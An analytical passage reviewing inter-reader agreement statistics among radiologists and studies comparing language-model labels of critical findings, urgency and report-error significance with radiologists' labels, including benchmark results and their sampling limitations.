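| | Each calls 50 critical | Each calls 4 critical | Each calls 2 critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say critical | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Only reader A says critical | 2 | 2 | 2 |
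| Only reader B says critical | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both say not critical | 48 | 94 | 96 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If two readers disagree on four of 100 reports, kappa is 0.92 when each calls 50 reports critical but 0.48 when each calls only 4 critical. Kappa is lower in the second case because the readers would agree on about 92 reports by chance, and four disagreements are about half of the roughly eight that remain.

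The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) removes this effect by fixing chance agreement at 50%:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

PABAK is 0.92 in all three columns because it depends only on observed agreement. This makes it useful for comparing tasks whose classes differ in size, but it can hide complete disagreement on the rare class. In the last column, kappa is rightly low because the readers don't agree on a single critical report. In the middle column, each reader confirms only half of the other's critical calls, which matters a good deal to a hospital that sends alerts based on them.

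Two measures of agreement can give very different results for the same readings. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, four radiologists assigned MRI scans to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Their kappa was 0.21, which counts as "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, but Gwet's coefficient was 0.65, or "substantial". Neither coefficient measures how often the radiologists agreed on the suspicious scans. A paper on critical findings should therefore print the full two-by-two table, or at least the share of each reader's critical calls that the other reader also made.

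### Two readers with different thresholds

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, compared two radiologists' judgements of clinical risk. Their benchmark, RadSaFE-200, contains 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and the radiologists rated the answer options rather than reports. For a question about a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel beside it, the wrong answer "pulmonary sequestration" is high-risk because it would lead to a different operation.

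A board-certified radiologist labelled all 865 options. A second radiologist, with six years' experience but no board certification, labelled them under the same written rules without seeing the first labels.

| Label | First reader flagged | Second reader flagged | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk: could plausibly lead to harm, delay or mismanagement | 33.4% | 69.0% | 59.8% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
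| Unsafe: directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation | 9.8% | 20.5% | 79.4% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Contradicts the supplied evidence | 39.5% | 3.8% | 61.7% | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The two statistics rank the labels differently. By PABAK, the readers agreed best on "unsafe", but by kappa they agreed best on "high-risk".

Wind and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different thresholds, and the high-risk labels fit that explanation well. The second reader confirmed 269 of the first reader's 289 high-risk options and flagged more than 300 others. The two readers apparently had a similar idea of risk, but the second set a much lower threshold.

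The threshold explanation is weaker for the contradiction label. After the exercise, both readers confirmed that they had understood the rule in the same way, and Wind and colleagues conclude that the difference "reflects threshold and not definition". If the second reader had only applied a higher threshold, nearly all of that reader's 33 contradictions should also appear among the first reader's 342. The published percentages imply that only 22 do, so the readers may have applied the same definition differently.

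With one reader of each kind, the comparison also can't show whether experience or personal habit caused the gap.

### Follow-up categories and severity grades

Few studies have had radiologists independently grade the urgency of the same reports. Results from related tasks suggest that radiologists agree less when a task depends more on judgement and less on reading the text. In *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention*, two radiologists classified how reports worded recommendations for further imaging, for example whether the wording was ambiguous or conditional, with a kappa between 0.85 and 0.94. They did not have to decide whether the patient needed the scan.

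In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists graded the discrepancies between CT reports and specialists' second opinions, partly by clinical importance, and agreed with a kappa of 0.67. About two thirds of the 70 cases had no discrepancy, so a large part of the task was deciding whether the report and the second opinion differed.

*Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* found even lower agreement, with an overall kappa of 0.44. Lung-RADS sorts lung cancer screening results into categories that determine follow-up. Readings from a tertiary hospital, which treats complex referred cases, agreed well with those of a specialist chest radiologist (0.82), but readings from non-tertiary hospitals agreed poorly with both (about 0.3). A study with two readers from the same kind of hospital could therefore greatly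 overestimate agreement across hospitals.

Six radiologists in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* graded 1,208 chest X-rays. Any two ranked the X-rays in a similar order, with Kendall correlations between 0.67 and 0.78. But all six gave the same grade to only 18%, and at least two radiologists differed by two or more grades on 23%. A severity threshold would select different patients depending on who graded the images.

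Readers in the Lung-RADS and COVID-19 studies worked from images, so they may have disagreed partly because they saw or measured different things. People who label reports all work from the same text, which removes that source of disagreement. The studies are therefore better evidence that readers use different cut points than of how much they would agree when labeling reports.

### Error, local practice or missing context

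A common definition of error in interpreting images, given by Brady (2017), is a substantial deviation from the consensus of one's peers. By that definition, a disagreement is an error only if there is a consensus. A missed bleed is an error, but radiologists may not agree on whether a benign extra finding in a CT report matters.

Some disagreement arises because individual radiologists are inconsistent. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung CT scans twice, and each changed their reading between normal and abnormal on 11 to 21 of them. In a blinded study in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, neuroradiologists read 119 outpatient head CT scans twice. The two readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases and differed on location or severity in another 9.2%, which is more disagreement than peer-review programmes usually report.

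Other disagreements come from local rules. Babiarz and Yousem describe a hospital list of 17 kinds of critical neuroradiology finding, agreed with the neurology, neurosurgery and ear, nose and throat departments. The list includes any "mass", whereas the American College of Radiology's scheme allows days to report a suspected cancer that poses no acute danger. Even within one hospital, the threshold for telephoning about a finding can change with the time of day. Health Imaging's *Critical findings lists can ensure timely calls, but beware overnotification* describes a study in which radiologists telephoned about low-severity findings more often at night. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this was because the trainees who read scans at night were less confident.

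Most of the actionable reports in the Dutch sample lost that label once a radiologist considered the patient's clinical situation, so missing context may matter most for judgments of significance. According to *Auditing radiology reports*, a known weakness of grading discrepancies by their clinical impact is that the impact is hard to judge from the request and the radiological data alone.

A report also reflects the radiologist's view of what matters. Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, compared labels from the King's College reports with labels from the scans themselves. The report labels identified 98.7% of abnormal scans but only 69.2% of those with bleeding, including tiny old bleeds called microhaemorrhages. Neuroradiologists in the group explained that colleagues often leave out findings irrelevant to the clinical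 question, and that one or two microhaemorrhages are common in ageing brains. A person or model labelling only the text cannot recover findings the radiologist left out.

### What "agreement with radiologists" can mean

A model that agrees with a panel's reference labels has matched the panel's rules, which can differ from the reporting radiologist's judgement. One King's College report described normal appearances inside the skull and mentioned a single microhaemorrhage. The radiologist who had seen the scan and written the report considered the finding unimportant, but the panel had decided in advance that any microhaemorrhage is abnormal. The project's trained classifier labelled the report normal, in line with the radiologist's view, and this was scored as an error.

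If the reference labels come from one reader, a model's score depends on that reader's threshold. A model that reproduced every high-risk label from the first RadSaFE reader would score 100% against that reader but 59.8% against the second. Reporting scores against each reader, along with the share of cases each one flags, would show this dependence.

Agreement among radiologists who label the same cases is a useful benchmark, but a model can agree with them more closely than they agree with one another. Suppose each radiologist's rating is a shared judgement plus independent personal noise. If two radiologists' ratings have a correlation of 0.40, a model that captured the shared judgement exactly would have a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with each of them. That calculation holds for ordinary correlation and only roughly for tau-b, but it explains how a system such as RadMatch can score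 0.45 against radiologists who reach 0.40 with each other. Such a score doesn't show that the system is a better judge than a radiologist, or that the shared judgement is right for the patient.

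## Studies that compare model labels with radiologists' labels

Radiologists who read the same reports often disagree about which findings are important. A study that compares a model with radiologists therefore tests both whether the model identifies the same findings and whether its importance labels match those particular radiologists' labels. Models usually identify the findings that radiologists do, but they are much less consistent in labeling importance, and they both overrate and underrate findings.

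### Listing critical findings

Talati, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, to list the critical findings in radiology reports. The models had to sort the findings into true critical findings, known or expected ones (such as a bleed that an earlier scan had already shown) and equivocal ones. Sorting them requires judging whether a finding is significant as well as whether it is present.

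To get enough critical findings in their sample, the researchers listed 102 findings, expanded the list to 210 terms, and searched for those terms in 440,537 reports from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The search matched 2,543 reports, and they took 252 of these. They used 50 to develop the prompt, 77 as a store of worked examples and 125 for the test. A radiology resident and an experienced radiologist categorised the findings in the test reports and settled their disagreements by consensus. A second test used 180 chest X-ray reports from another public collection, CheXpert Plus.

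The team prompted the model for a structured list of findings in each group. They compared a prompt without examples, prompts with one to five fixed examples, and a prompt with the five stored examples most similar to each report. Five fixed examples worked best for true critical findings, raising the score for word overlap with the reference answers from 0.69 without examples to 0.78. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores lower, but the team used it only to choose the prompt.

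On the MIMIC-III test reports, GPT-4 identified true critical findings with 90.1% precision and 86.9% sensitivity, compared with 75.6% and 77.4% for Mistral-7B. The published percentages correspond to the counts below. A wrong entry is a finding that the model put in a group where the radiologists had not put it.

| | Findings according to radiologists | GPT-4: found | GPT-4: wrong entries | Mistral-7B: found | Mistral-7B: wrong entries |
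|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC-III reports** | | | | | |
| True critical | 84 | 73 | 8 | 65 | 21 |
| Known or expected | 20 | 17 | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| Equivocal | 35 | 33 | 8 | 26 | 37 |
| **Chest X-ray reports** | | | | | |
| True critical | 58 | 57 | 12 | 54 | 18 |
| Known or expected | 14 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 26 |
| Equivocal | 20 | 17 | 7 | 16 | 31 |

Mistral-7B found most of the true critical findings in both sets, but about two thirds of its entries under "known or expected" were wrong. A wrong entry may be a real finding placed in the wrong group, which counts as a miss in one group and a wrong entry in another. The smaller model's main weakness may therefore be sorting findings rather than detecting them. The researchers had also tuned the prompt on GPT-4, which put Mistral-7B at a disadvantage.

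Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) quotes Talati as describing an evaluation of more than 400 reports. The two samples together contain that many, but the figures of 90% and 87% come from 123 test reports. Two other test reports triggered the model provider's content filter and got no answer, a failure that an alerting system would also have to handle. The model detected 73 of 84 findings, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 93%, even if the sample represented hospital reports perfectly.

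The sample probably doesn't represent all critical reports in MIMIC-III. The search terms matched only 0.6% of the MIMIC-III reports. In the Dutch hospital sample, 2.3% of reports were critical even by the narrowest definition, and MIMIC-III's intensive care patients should have more critical findings than the average hospital patient. The search therefore seems to have missed many critical reports, perhaps most, and probably those with unusual wording. These would also be harder for a model to detect, so its sensitivity across all reports may be lower than 86.9%.

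The sample also provides no information about the reports that the search excluded. If GPT-4 listed a wrong critical finding in just 1% of those roughly 438,000 reports, it would raise about 4,400 false alerts, more than the number of reports that matched the search. Nobody has measured that rate, which would largely determine whether clinicians could use the alerts.

### Asking for a judgement without defining it

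Unlike Talati and colleagues, who showed their models examples of each group, Kanzawa, Kurokawa and colleagues gave theirs no definition in *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o*. They took 100 chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection, 50 with an abnormality label and 50 without. A radiologist with eight years of experience wrote a new report on each image and decided whether the patient needed further assessment. The radiologist followed written criteria under which nodules, pleural effusions and an enlarged heart need assessment, but old rib fractures, pacemakers and scars don't.

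By these criteria, 44 cases were positive and 56 negative. Another radiologist checked that no report stated outright that the patient needed further assessment. The models then received the reports with a one-sentence request to identify the patients who needed it. Each model answered five times in separate sessions, giving 500 answers per model.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Positive answers on the 44 positive cases | 98 of 220 | 164 of 220 |
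| Sensitivity | 44.5% | 74.5% |
| Positive answers on the 56 negative cases | 0 of 280 | 15 of 280 |
| Specificity | 100% | 94.6% |
| Share of all answers that were positive | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The radiologist flagged 44% of the cases, more than either model did. GPT-4 flagged fewer than half as many as the radiologist, and every case it flagged was correct, which suggests that its threshold was much higher. GPT-4o's threshold was closer to the radiologist's, but it raised a few false alarms.

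Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are differences of definition. In all five sessions, it failed to flag two reports of a raised diaphragm and one of overinflated lungs. These three reports account for 15 of its 56 misses. The written criteria don't mention a raised diaphragm, so the radiologist had classed it as positive by personal judgement, with a colleague's agreement. GPT-4o, which was not given the criteria, could hardly have guessed this. Kanzawa and colleagues present leaving out the criteria as a strength, since it shows what the model can do unaided. It also makes the results hard to apply, because a hospital that wants its own rules followed would put them in the prompt.

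The confidence intervals are too narrow. The researchers calculated 68% to 80% for GPT-4o's sensitivity as if they had 220 independent positive cases, but these were 44 reports, each counted five times. If the model nearly always gave the same answer on each report, an interval of about 60% to 85% would be more realistic. According to the published account, some misses came from answers that changed between sessions, so the right interval is somewhere between the two.

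Most of the negative cases were also easy. The radiologist found nothing in 40 of the 56, and the other 16 had a benign finding such as a catheter or the after-effects of surgery. If GPT-4o never flagged a report with no findings, all 15 of its false alarms came from the 80 answers on those 16 reports, and its specificity on them was 81%, compared with 94.6% on all 56. But the researchers made the positive cases harder than they often are in practice, where a report may say "CT recommended" in its last line.

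Kanzawa and colleagues conclude that clinicians would still have to read every report, because the model misses too many positive ones. Their positive class is much wider than "critical" and includes any nodule or enlarged heart, so the results give little evidence of how well either model would separate a tension pneumothorax from a small effusion.

### Similar ranking, different labels

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured separately how well a model orders findings by urgency and which urgency levels it assigns. They tested Qwen2-72B, an openly available model, with their LEAVS prompts on 200 abdominal CT reports. Five human annotators each labelled 100 to 150 of the reports. The reference standard was the annotators' majority vote for whether a finding was present and their average rating for its urgency.

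In labeling whether findings were present, LEAVS missed fewer than the average annotator (92% sensitivity versus 86%) but had lower precision (87% versus 94%). The annotators' averages come from the easier cases, which had agreed labels.

On urgency, LEAVS reached a Kendall's tau-b of 0.58 and the average annotator reached 0.56, but on different sets of cases. On the cases used to score the annotators, LEAVS averaged 0.53, and the difference from the annotators wasn't statistically significant. LEAVS did better on the liver, gallbladder and kidneys (0.61 to 0.64) than on the bowels (0.46), which had only 45 cases and a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.65.

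Individual annotators' scores varied widely around the average. One reached 0.72 and was significantly better than LEAVS on the same cases, while another reached 0.34 and was significantly worse. The model ranks urgency as well as the average annotator, but a department could do better by choosing the right annotator.

Tau-b does not measure whether raters use the same levels, and the model and the annotators used them very differently. LEAVS rated 4.6% of findings normal, expected or chronic, while each annotator rated between 35.3% and 82.4% in that category. LEAVS rated 15.6% high, meaning in need of immediate treatment, while each annotator rated between 0.3% and 4.1% high. The next table adds up the published shares to show the size of the positive class at each possible cut point. It leaves out one annotator, who rated 65.1% of findings normal and 0.3% high.

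| A finding is positive if its urgency is | LEAVS | Annotator 1 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or above | 95.4% | 45.7% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 17.6% |
| Medium or above | 54.0% | 24.9% | 28.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| High | 15.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

At every cut point, the model's positive class is larger than any annotator's, which limits its precision even if it ranks every finding perfectly. If the model and annotator 4 had rated the same findings, and the model had labeled high everything that annotator 4 did, 4.1 of every 15.6 high labels from the model would be right, a precision of 26%. The same calculation gives 6% with annotator 1's labels as the reference standard. The best possible precision is 53% at the middle cut point and 68% at the lowest, both with annotator 3.

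Using the model's labels to select normal findings would fail in another way. Annotator 3 called 35.3% of findings normal, the lowest share of any annotator. The model labeled only 4.6% of findings normal, so it could have given that label to at most 13% of the findings Annotator 3 called normal. A researcher using the labels to select healthy organs for a comparison group would exclude most of them, and would be most likely to exclude organs with trivial or long-known findings.

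A researcher could correct part of this by moving the model's labels down one level. If LEAVS's "high" is read as the annotators' "medium or above", the positive class is 15.6%, within their range of 9.4% to 28.4%. If its "medium or above" is read as their "low or above", the class is 54.0%, also within their range. But no level then remains for the annotators' "high", so a four-level answer from this model can't single out the emergencies. A class of the right size may also contain the wrong findings, since the model ranks findings only about as well as an average annotator.

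Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that the model is conservative and tends to overstate urgency. The design of the prompts may also contribute, because after the first step the model receives only the sentences it selected as informative about one organ. A known cancer, recent surgery or an earlier scan mentioned elsewhere in the report could show that a finding is expected, but that sentence may be missing when the model rates urgency. Giving the model the whole report at that step would test how much this matters.

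The annotators in the table also disagree with each other, which limits what a correction could achieve. At the lowest cut point, annotator 5 would flag 17.6% of findings and annotator 3 would flag 64.7%, so a researcher has to choose which annotator's threshold to match before adjusting the model.

Language models don't always over-call. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that reason about brain MRI scans, a model and two neuroradiologists independently judged 60 steps of AI-written reasoning on tumour cases. Each graded every step from 1 to 5 and marked whether it contained a critical error. Weighted kappa for the grades was 0.74 between the model and one neuroradiologist, 0.65 between the model and the other, and 0.82 between the two neuroradiologists.

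The judge did much worse on critical errors. The published percentages imply that the reviewers flagged 31 and 28 of the 60 steps, and that the judge flagged 15. Both reviewers also flagged all 15, so the judge's specificity was 100%, but its sensitivity was only 48% against one reviewer's labels and 54% against the other's. Kappa between the judge and each reviewer was 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.77 between the two reviewers. The model was grading steps in an argument here, not findings in a report, but the result still resembles LEAVS in reverse, with a judge that graded tolerably well but applied far too strict a threshold for "critical".

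### When radiologists reject a model's labels

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed labels that language models had taken from chest X-ray reports. The majority verdict was "disagree" in 61.9% of 1,000 cases. The labels record only the presence of 12 conditions, such as pleural effusion or a lung nodule, which should be easier to judge than their significance.

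The result depended on several steps. GPT-4o first extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 reports. A second, smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to the 12 conditions without seeing the reports. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then looked at the images and the suggested labels, also without the reports, with three radiologists to each image. Each radiologist chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree" for an image's whole set of labels.

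The researchers chose the 1,000 cases by the number of suggested labels: 300 had one label, 300 had two, 319 had three and 81 had four or more. None was normal, and 70% had at least two conditions, so the sample leaves out the easy cases that are common in routine work. A case needed two "agree all" votes out of three to pass. The instructions told the radiologists to choose "agree mostly" when the labels were plausible but a finding was subtle. The researchers counted these votes as "disagree" after finding that the radiologists hadn't used the two "agree" options consistently.

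One wrong label out of 12 was therefore enough to fail a case. If each label were right 92% of the time and mistakes were independent, all 12 would be right in 37% of cases, which is about the share that passed. The real mistakes were probably spread less evenly. The radiologists agreed least on airspace opacity, a vague term for any dense patch in the lung. Kappa between each radiologist and the majority was 0.48 for airspace opacity and above 0.6 for every other condition. It was present in 85% of the cases, according to the final labels.

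A rejected label set also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o made an error. The radiologist who wrote the report may have seen something the reviewers missed, or known the patient's history, which the reviewers didn't have. GPT-4o may also have read the report correctly, and Phi-4-Reasoning may have matched the finding to the wrong condition. The instructions for the matching step counted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as airspace opacity, and a reviewer could fairly reject that. The 61.9% measures how often radiologists looking at the image accepted a label set taken from the report, not GPT-4o's accuracy in reading reports.

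The figure might make the labels look more reliable than they are, because the reviewers saw the suggested labels before they voted, and people who see a suggestion tend to accept it. Wei and colleagues value the suggestions because they save time and prevent omissions. A control group that labelled the same images without suggestions would have shown how far the suggestions swayed the reviewers.

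The final benchmark consists of 200 cases chosen from the 381 that passed, in which a language model's reading of the report matched what the reviewers saw. The reference standard for future AI systems therefore excludes cases where the two differed. The researchers favoured rare conditions and cases with many findings, so the 200 cases aren't simple, but the report, two language models and at least two radiologists agree on each one.

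### Explicit lists and newer models

The best results come from studies in which the prompt contained an agreed list or rule. Kondepudi and colleagues, who tested AI-written reports on brain, head and neck scans, gave a language model the American Society of Neuroradiology's consensus list of critical findings. They asked it to flag every report that could plausibly contain one, and reported an expert-verified sensitivity of 99.9%. They then applied the model to all 1,155 patients scanned in one week of January 2026 across the University of Michigan's health system. Clinicians reviewed the flagged reports and found a critical finding in 155 patients.

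In one week, the model screened reports written by the team's own AI system and flagged 187 of them. Of these, 134 belonged to patients who had a critical finding, a precision of 72%. The model missed the other 21 patients with critical findings because their AI-written reports didn't mention the finding, so its labelling was more reliable that week than the reports themselves.

This is stronger evidence than a curated sample, since the study included every patient and 13% of them had a critical finding. One weakness is that the clinicians reviewed only flagged reports. If the screen missed a critical finding in a radiologist's own report and nothing else flagged that patient, the study would have counted the patient as non-critical. The screen's sensitivity of 99.9% makes such misses unlikely, but that figure presumably comes from a different set of cases, because a single miss among 155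 would lower it to 99.4%.

The same team tested whether current models could grade the urgency of scans as unremarkable, routine or urgent. Given the radiologists' true findings, the models were right more than 96% of the time. The test set had 300 scans, split equally among the three grades. A balanced set has fewer borderline cases than there are in a hospital, since an unremarkable scan and a large bleed are easy to tell apart. Still, the result shows that models newer than GPT-4 can apply a coarse scale well when they have accurate findings.

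CAD-RADS uses an explicit rule to grade how severely the coronary arteries are narrowed on cardiac CT, and each category has a matching recommendation for what to do next. In *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 assign these categories to 2,100 reports from the findings section alone. Two radiologists graded the reports as the reference standard and disagreed on only 12 (0.6%). People agree far more on a category that follows from a stated percentage of narrowing than on whether something is "urgent", so a model label that differs from the radiologists' is much more likely to be a real error on this scale than on an urgency scale.

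Published guidelines also cover recommendations for follow-up scans. In *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, GPT-4o, a radiology resident and an experienced radiologist each proposed the type and timing of the next examination for reports from routine care. Two other radiologists rated the proposals using the guidelines of professional societies and judged GPT-4o's about as good as the experienced radiologist's and better than the resident's. Results were best on lung and pancreas scans and weaker, for all three, on head and neck scans. The same paper cites a study of 1,009 chest CT reports at one hospital, in which follow-up advice for lung nodules matched the guidelines in 92.8% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 94.6% for the Chinese model ERNIE. At most 3.5% of the recommendations were harmful.

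These studies rate whether a model's answer is acceptable, while Talati, Kanzawa and their colleagues counted how often it was identical to a radiologist's. Rating is fairer when several answers are acceptable, such as a scan after three months or after four. It is less useful for deciding whether to send an alert, because that answer has to be yes or no.

### From one hospital to the next

A model that matches the radiologists at one hospital may not match those at another. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from \[18F\]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, tested this on reports on scans of lung cancer patients. They looked for actionable incidental findings, meaning findings unrelated to the reason for the scan that need treatment or observation, such as a widened aorta. Their definition depended on the patient.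 Emphysema is common in people with lung cancer, so it counted only if the report called it severe or used a similar word.

Unlike Talati and colleagues, they found that prompting with worked examples didn't work well in early experiments, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,999 reports that a nuclear medicine physician had labelled. Fine-tuning is more specialised than prompting, so the results don't transfer directly to a general-purpose model, but they show what happens to labels that fit one site closely.

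| | Same centre | Another London hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | 250 | 460 |
| Reports with an actionable incidental finding | 42% | 62% |
| Average length (tokens) | 406 | 570 |
| F1 for the whole report | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| F1 for the exact sentences | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The drop may be partly due to the second hospital's reports, which were longer and contained nearly twice as many sentences about incidental findings, giving the model more chances to make errors. Two physicians labelled these reports, one of whom had also labelled the first centre's. Their kappa was 0.75 before they resolved their disagreements, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a slightly different human threshold. The sentence scores also understate the model's usefulness, because an extracted sentence counts as correct only if it matches almost exactly. Barlow and colleagues found that many of the mismatches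 would not matter to a clinician.

### What small, selected samples can't show

Researchers select their cases because critical reports are rare. Measuring a sensitivity of around 87% to within five percentage points requires about 175 critical reports. If 2.3% of reports are critical, as in the Dutch sample, a researcher would have to label about 7,600 consecutive reports to find them. Searching for keywords or taking equal numbers from each category requires far less labeling, and the resulting sensitivity is valid if the selected critical cases resemble those not selected.

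Precision depends on prevalence, so precision measured on a selected sample doesn't carry over directly to routine reports. Kanzawa and colleagues' sample had 44% positive cases, and Rong and colleagues took 300 reports from each of seven categories. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but neither sample resembles the mix of reports in a hospital.

*Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) introduces a set of 6,393 reports labelled for follow-up imaging and uses it to compare GPT-4o and an open model with classifiers trained for the task. The reports come from 586 patients, about 11 per patient. Reports on the same patient often describe the same nodule in nearly the same words, so the set contains much less independent information than the same number of reports from different patients would.

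Nearly all of these studies are retrospective, meaning the researchers applied the model to old reports. They can measure whether the model's label matches a radiologist's, but not what a clinician would do with it. Talati and colleagues had neither the images nor any clinical information beyond the report, and didn't study the effect on patients. Kondepudi and colleagues followed patients as they came in, but ran their system silently, so no clinician received an alert. A trial would have to compare how quickly patients with critical findings received treatment with and without alerts, and count how often unnecessary alerts interrupted clinicians' work.

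## Experiments that change the prompt, the wording or the patient

A model and a radiologist can disagree about a report because of its wording, the prompt or a detail about the patient, and comparing their labels doesn't show which. Researchers can find out by changing one of these and keeping everything else fixed. The label should change if the difference affects the patient's care and stay the same otherwise. Someone has to decide in advance which changes matter, which is itself a judgement of clinical significance.

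### Harmful errors and harmless rewording

ReEvalMed, a benchmark for systems that grade chest X-ray reports, contains 400 pairs of reports. Each pair consists of a report from the large public collection MIMIC-CXR and an altered copy. In 200 pairs the alteration could affect diagnosis or treatment, and in the other 200 it is clinically harmless. Clinicians helped develop the criteria, and the benchmark covers 12 kinds of change.

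| Kind of change | Significant | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | A 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm mass | A breathing tube within 1 cm of the fork of the windpipe is now within 0.9 cm |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax is present" | "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion" |
| Uncertainty | Pneumonia that the X-ray could neither confirm nor exclude becomes definite | A "possible" infiltrate becomes a "likely" one |

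The last example is debatable because the CLEAR scheme counts "likely" findings as positive. Under that scheme, the change would probably move the infiltrate from unclear to positive.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* tested eight models on these pairs with two kinds of prompt. In the one-pass version, a single prompt asked the model to list every difference between the two reports and rate each as critical, significant or insignificant. A pair counted as significant if the model rated at least one difference critical or significant. In the two-pass version, the first prompt asked the model to list the differences and classify each by type. A separate prompt for each difference then asked how significant it was and gave criteria for that type of change.

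| Model | One pass: significant errors caught | One pass: harmless changes accepted | Two passes: significant errors caught | Two passes: harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
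| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

With one pass, seven of the eight models caught more than 90% of the significant errors, but most of them also rejected many harmless changes. Qwen3-8B scored close to what a program would get by calling every change significant, which is 100% on the significant errors and 0% on the harmless changes. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both kinds of change.

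Half of ReEvalMed's pairs contain a significant error, which makes a judge that calls too many errors significant look better than it would if such errors were rarer. Radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged in MetricEval-BodyCT as significant. If the same share of report pairs contained a significant error, and GPT-5.1 flagged every harmless change that it didn't accept, only 41% of its flags would be right. Under the same assumptions, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be 70%.

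The scoring rule may exaggerate some of the failures. The published formula counts a model as accepting a harmless change only if it lists at least one insignificant difference and no significant ones. If a model sensibly reports no error between two equivalent sentences, its answer fits neither class. This may partly explain why MedGemma-4B's one-pass scores of 49% and 9% add up to well under 100%, the total expected from random guessing between two classes.

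A judge could score well on ReEvalMed by treating heavy rewording as a sign of harmlessness. BLEU, an older measure that counts the short runs of words two texts share, got only 19% of the harmful copies and 19% of the harmless copies right at its best balanced cut point, so reversing its verdicts would get 81% of each right. The harmless copies must therefore usually differ from their originals in more words than the harmful copies do. The large models evidently didn't follow this rule, since most of them rejected many harmless copies, but a model trained on similar pairs might learn it.

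### Why a second step moved the errors around

Splitting the task into two passes hardly changed overall accuracy, which averaged 66.7% with one pass and 68.1% with two across the eight models and both halves of the benchmark. Three models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5.1 accepted many more harmless changes and missed a few more errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite.

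This is partly because one significant difference decides the whole pair. As with the any-positive rule for whole reports, each extra difference a model lists is another chance for a false alarm to decide the result. The second step can dismiss a trivial difference but can't recover one the first step missed. Whether a model gains from the two steps therefore depends on how many differences it lists and how strictly it rates each one on its own.

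Mistakes in the first step also carry over to the second. GPT-5.1 classified 113 changes as differences of description, such as a mass's shape or margins, when the benchmark had 60. The second prompt would therefore have applied the criteria for description to some changes of another kind. Gemini 3 Pro and LingShu-32B left many changes unclassified, so some of their losses may come from faulty formatting rather than poor medical judgement.

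### Training on synthetic pairs

To correct the over-calling, *Beyond Scalar Scores* trained two small models on 4,000 new pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the pairs by writing one harmful and one harmless copy of each of 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. A clinician reviewed 400 pairs and found problems with 28. In one, the supposed error had left the report unchanged. In another, a normal report had been changed to say the image was too blurred to read, which the clinician considered insignificant because the patient would only need another X-ray.

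The training had two stages. The first taught the models to produce correct answers in the right format. The second trained them to prefer an answer with the correct severity rating over one with the opposite rating.

| Model and prompt | Significant errors caught: before | After | Harmless changes accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one pass | 96.5% | 86.0% | 8.0% | 39.5% |
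| Qwen3-8B, two passes | 95.5% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 70.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, one pass | 49.0% | 75.5% | 9.0% | 80.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, two passes | 67.0% | 66.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |

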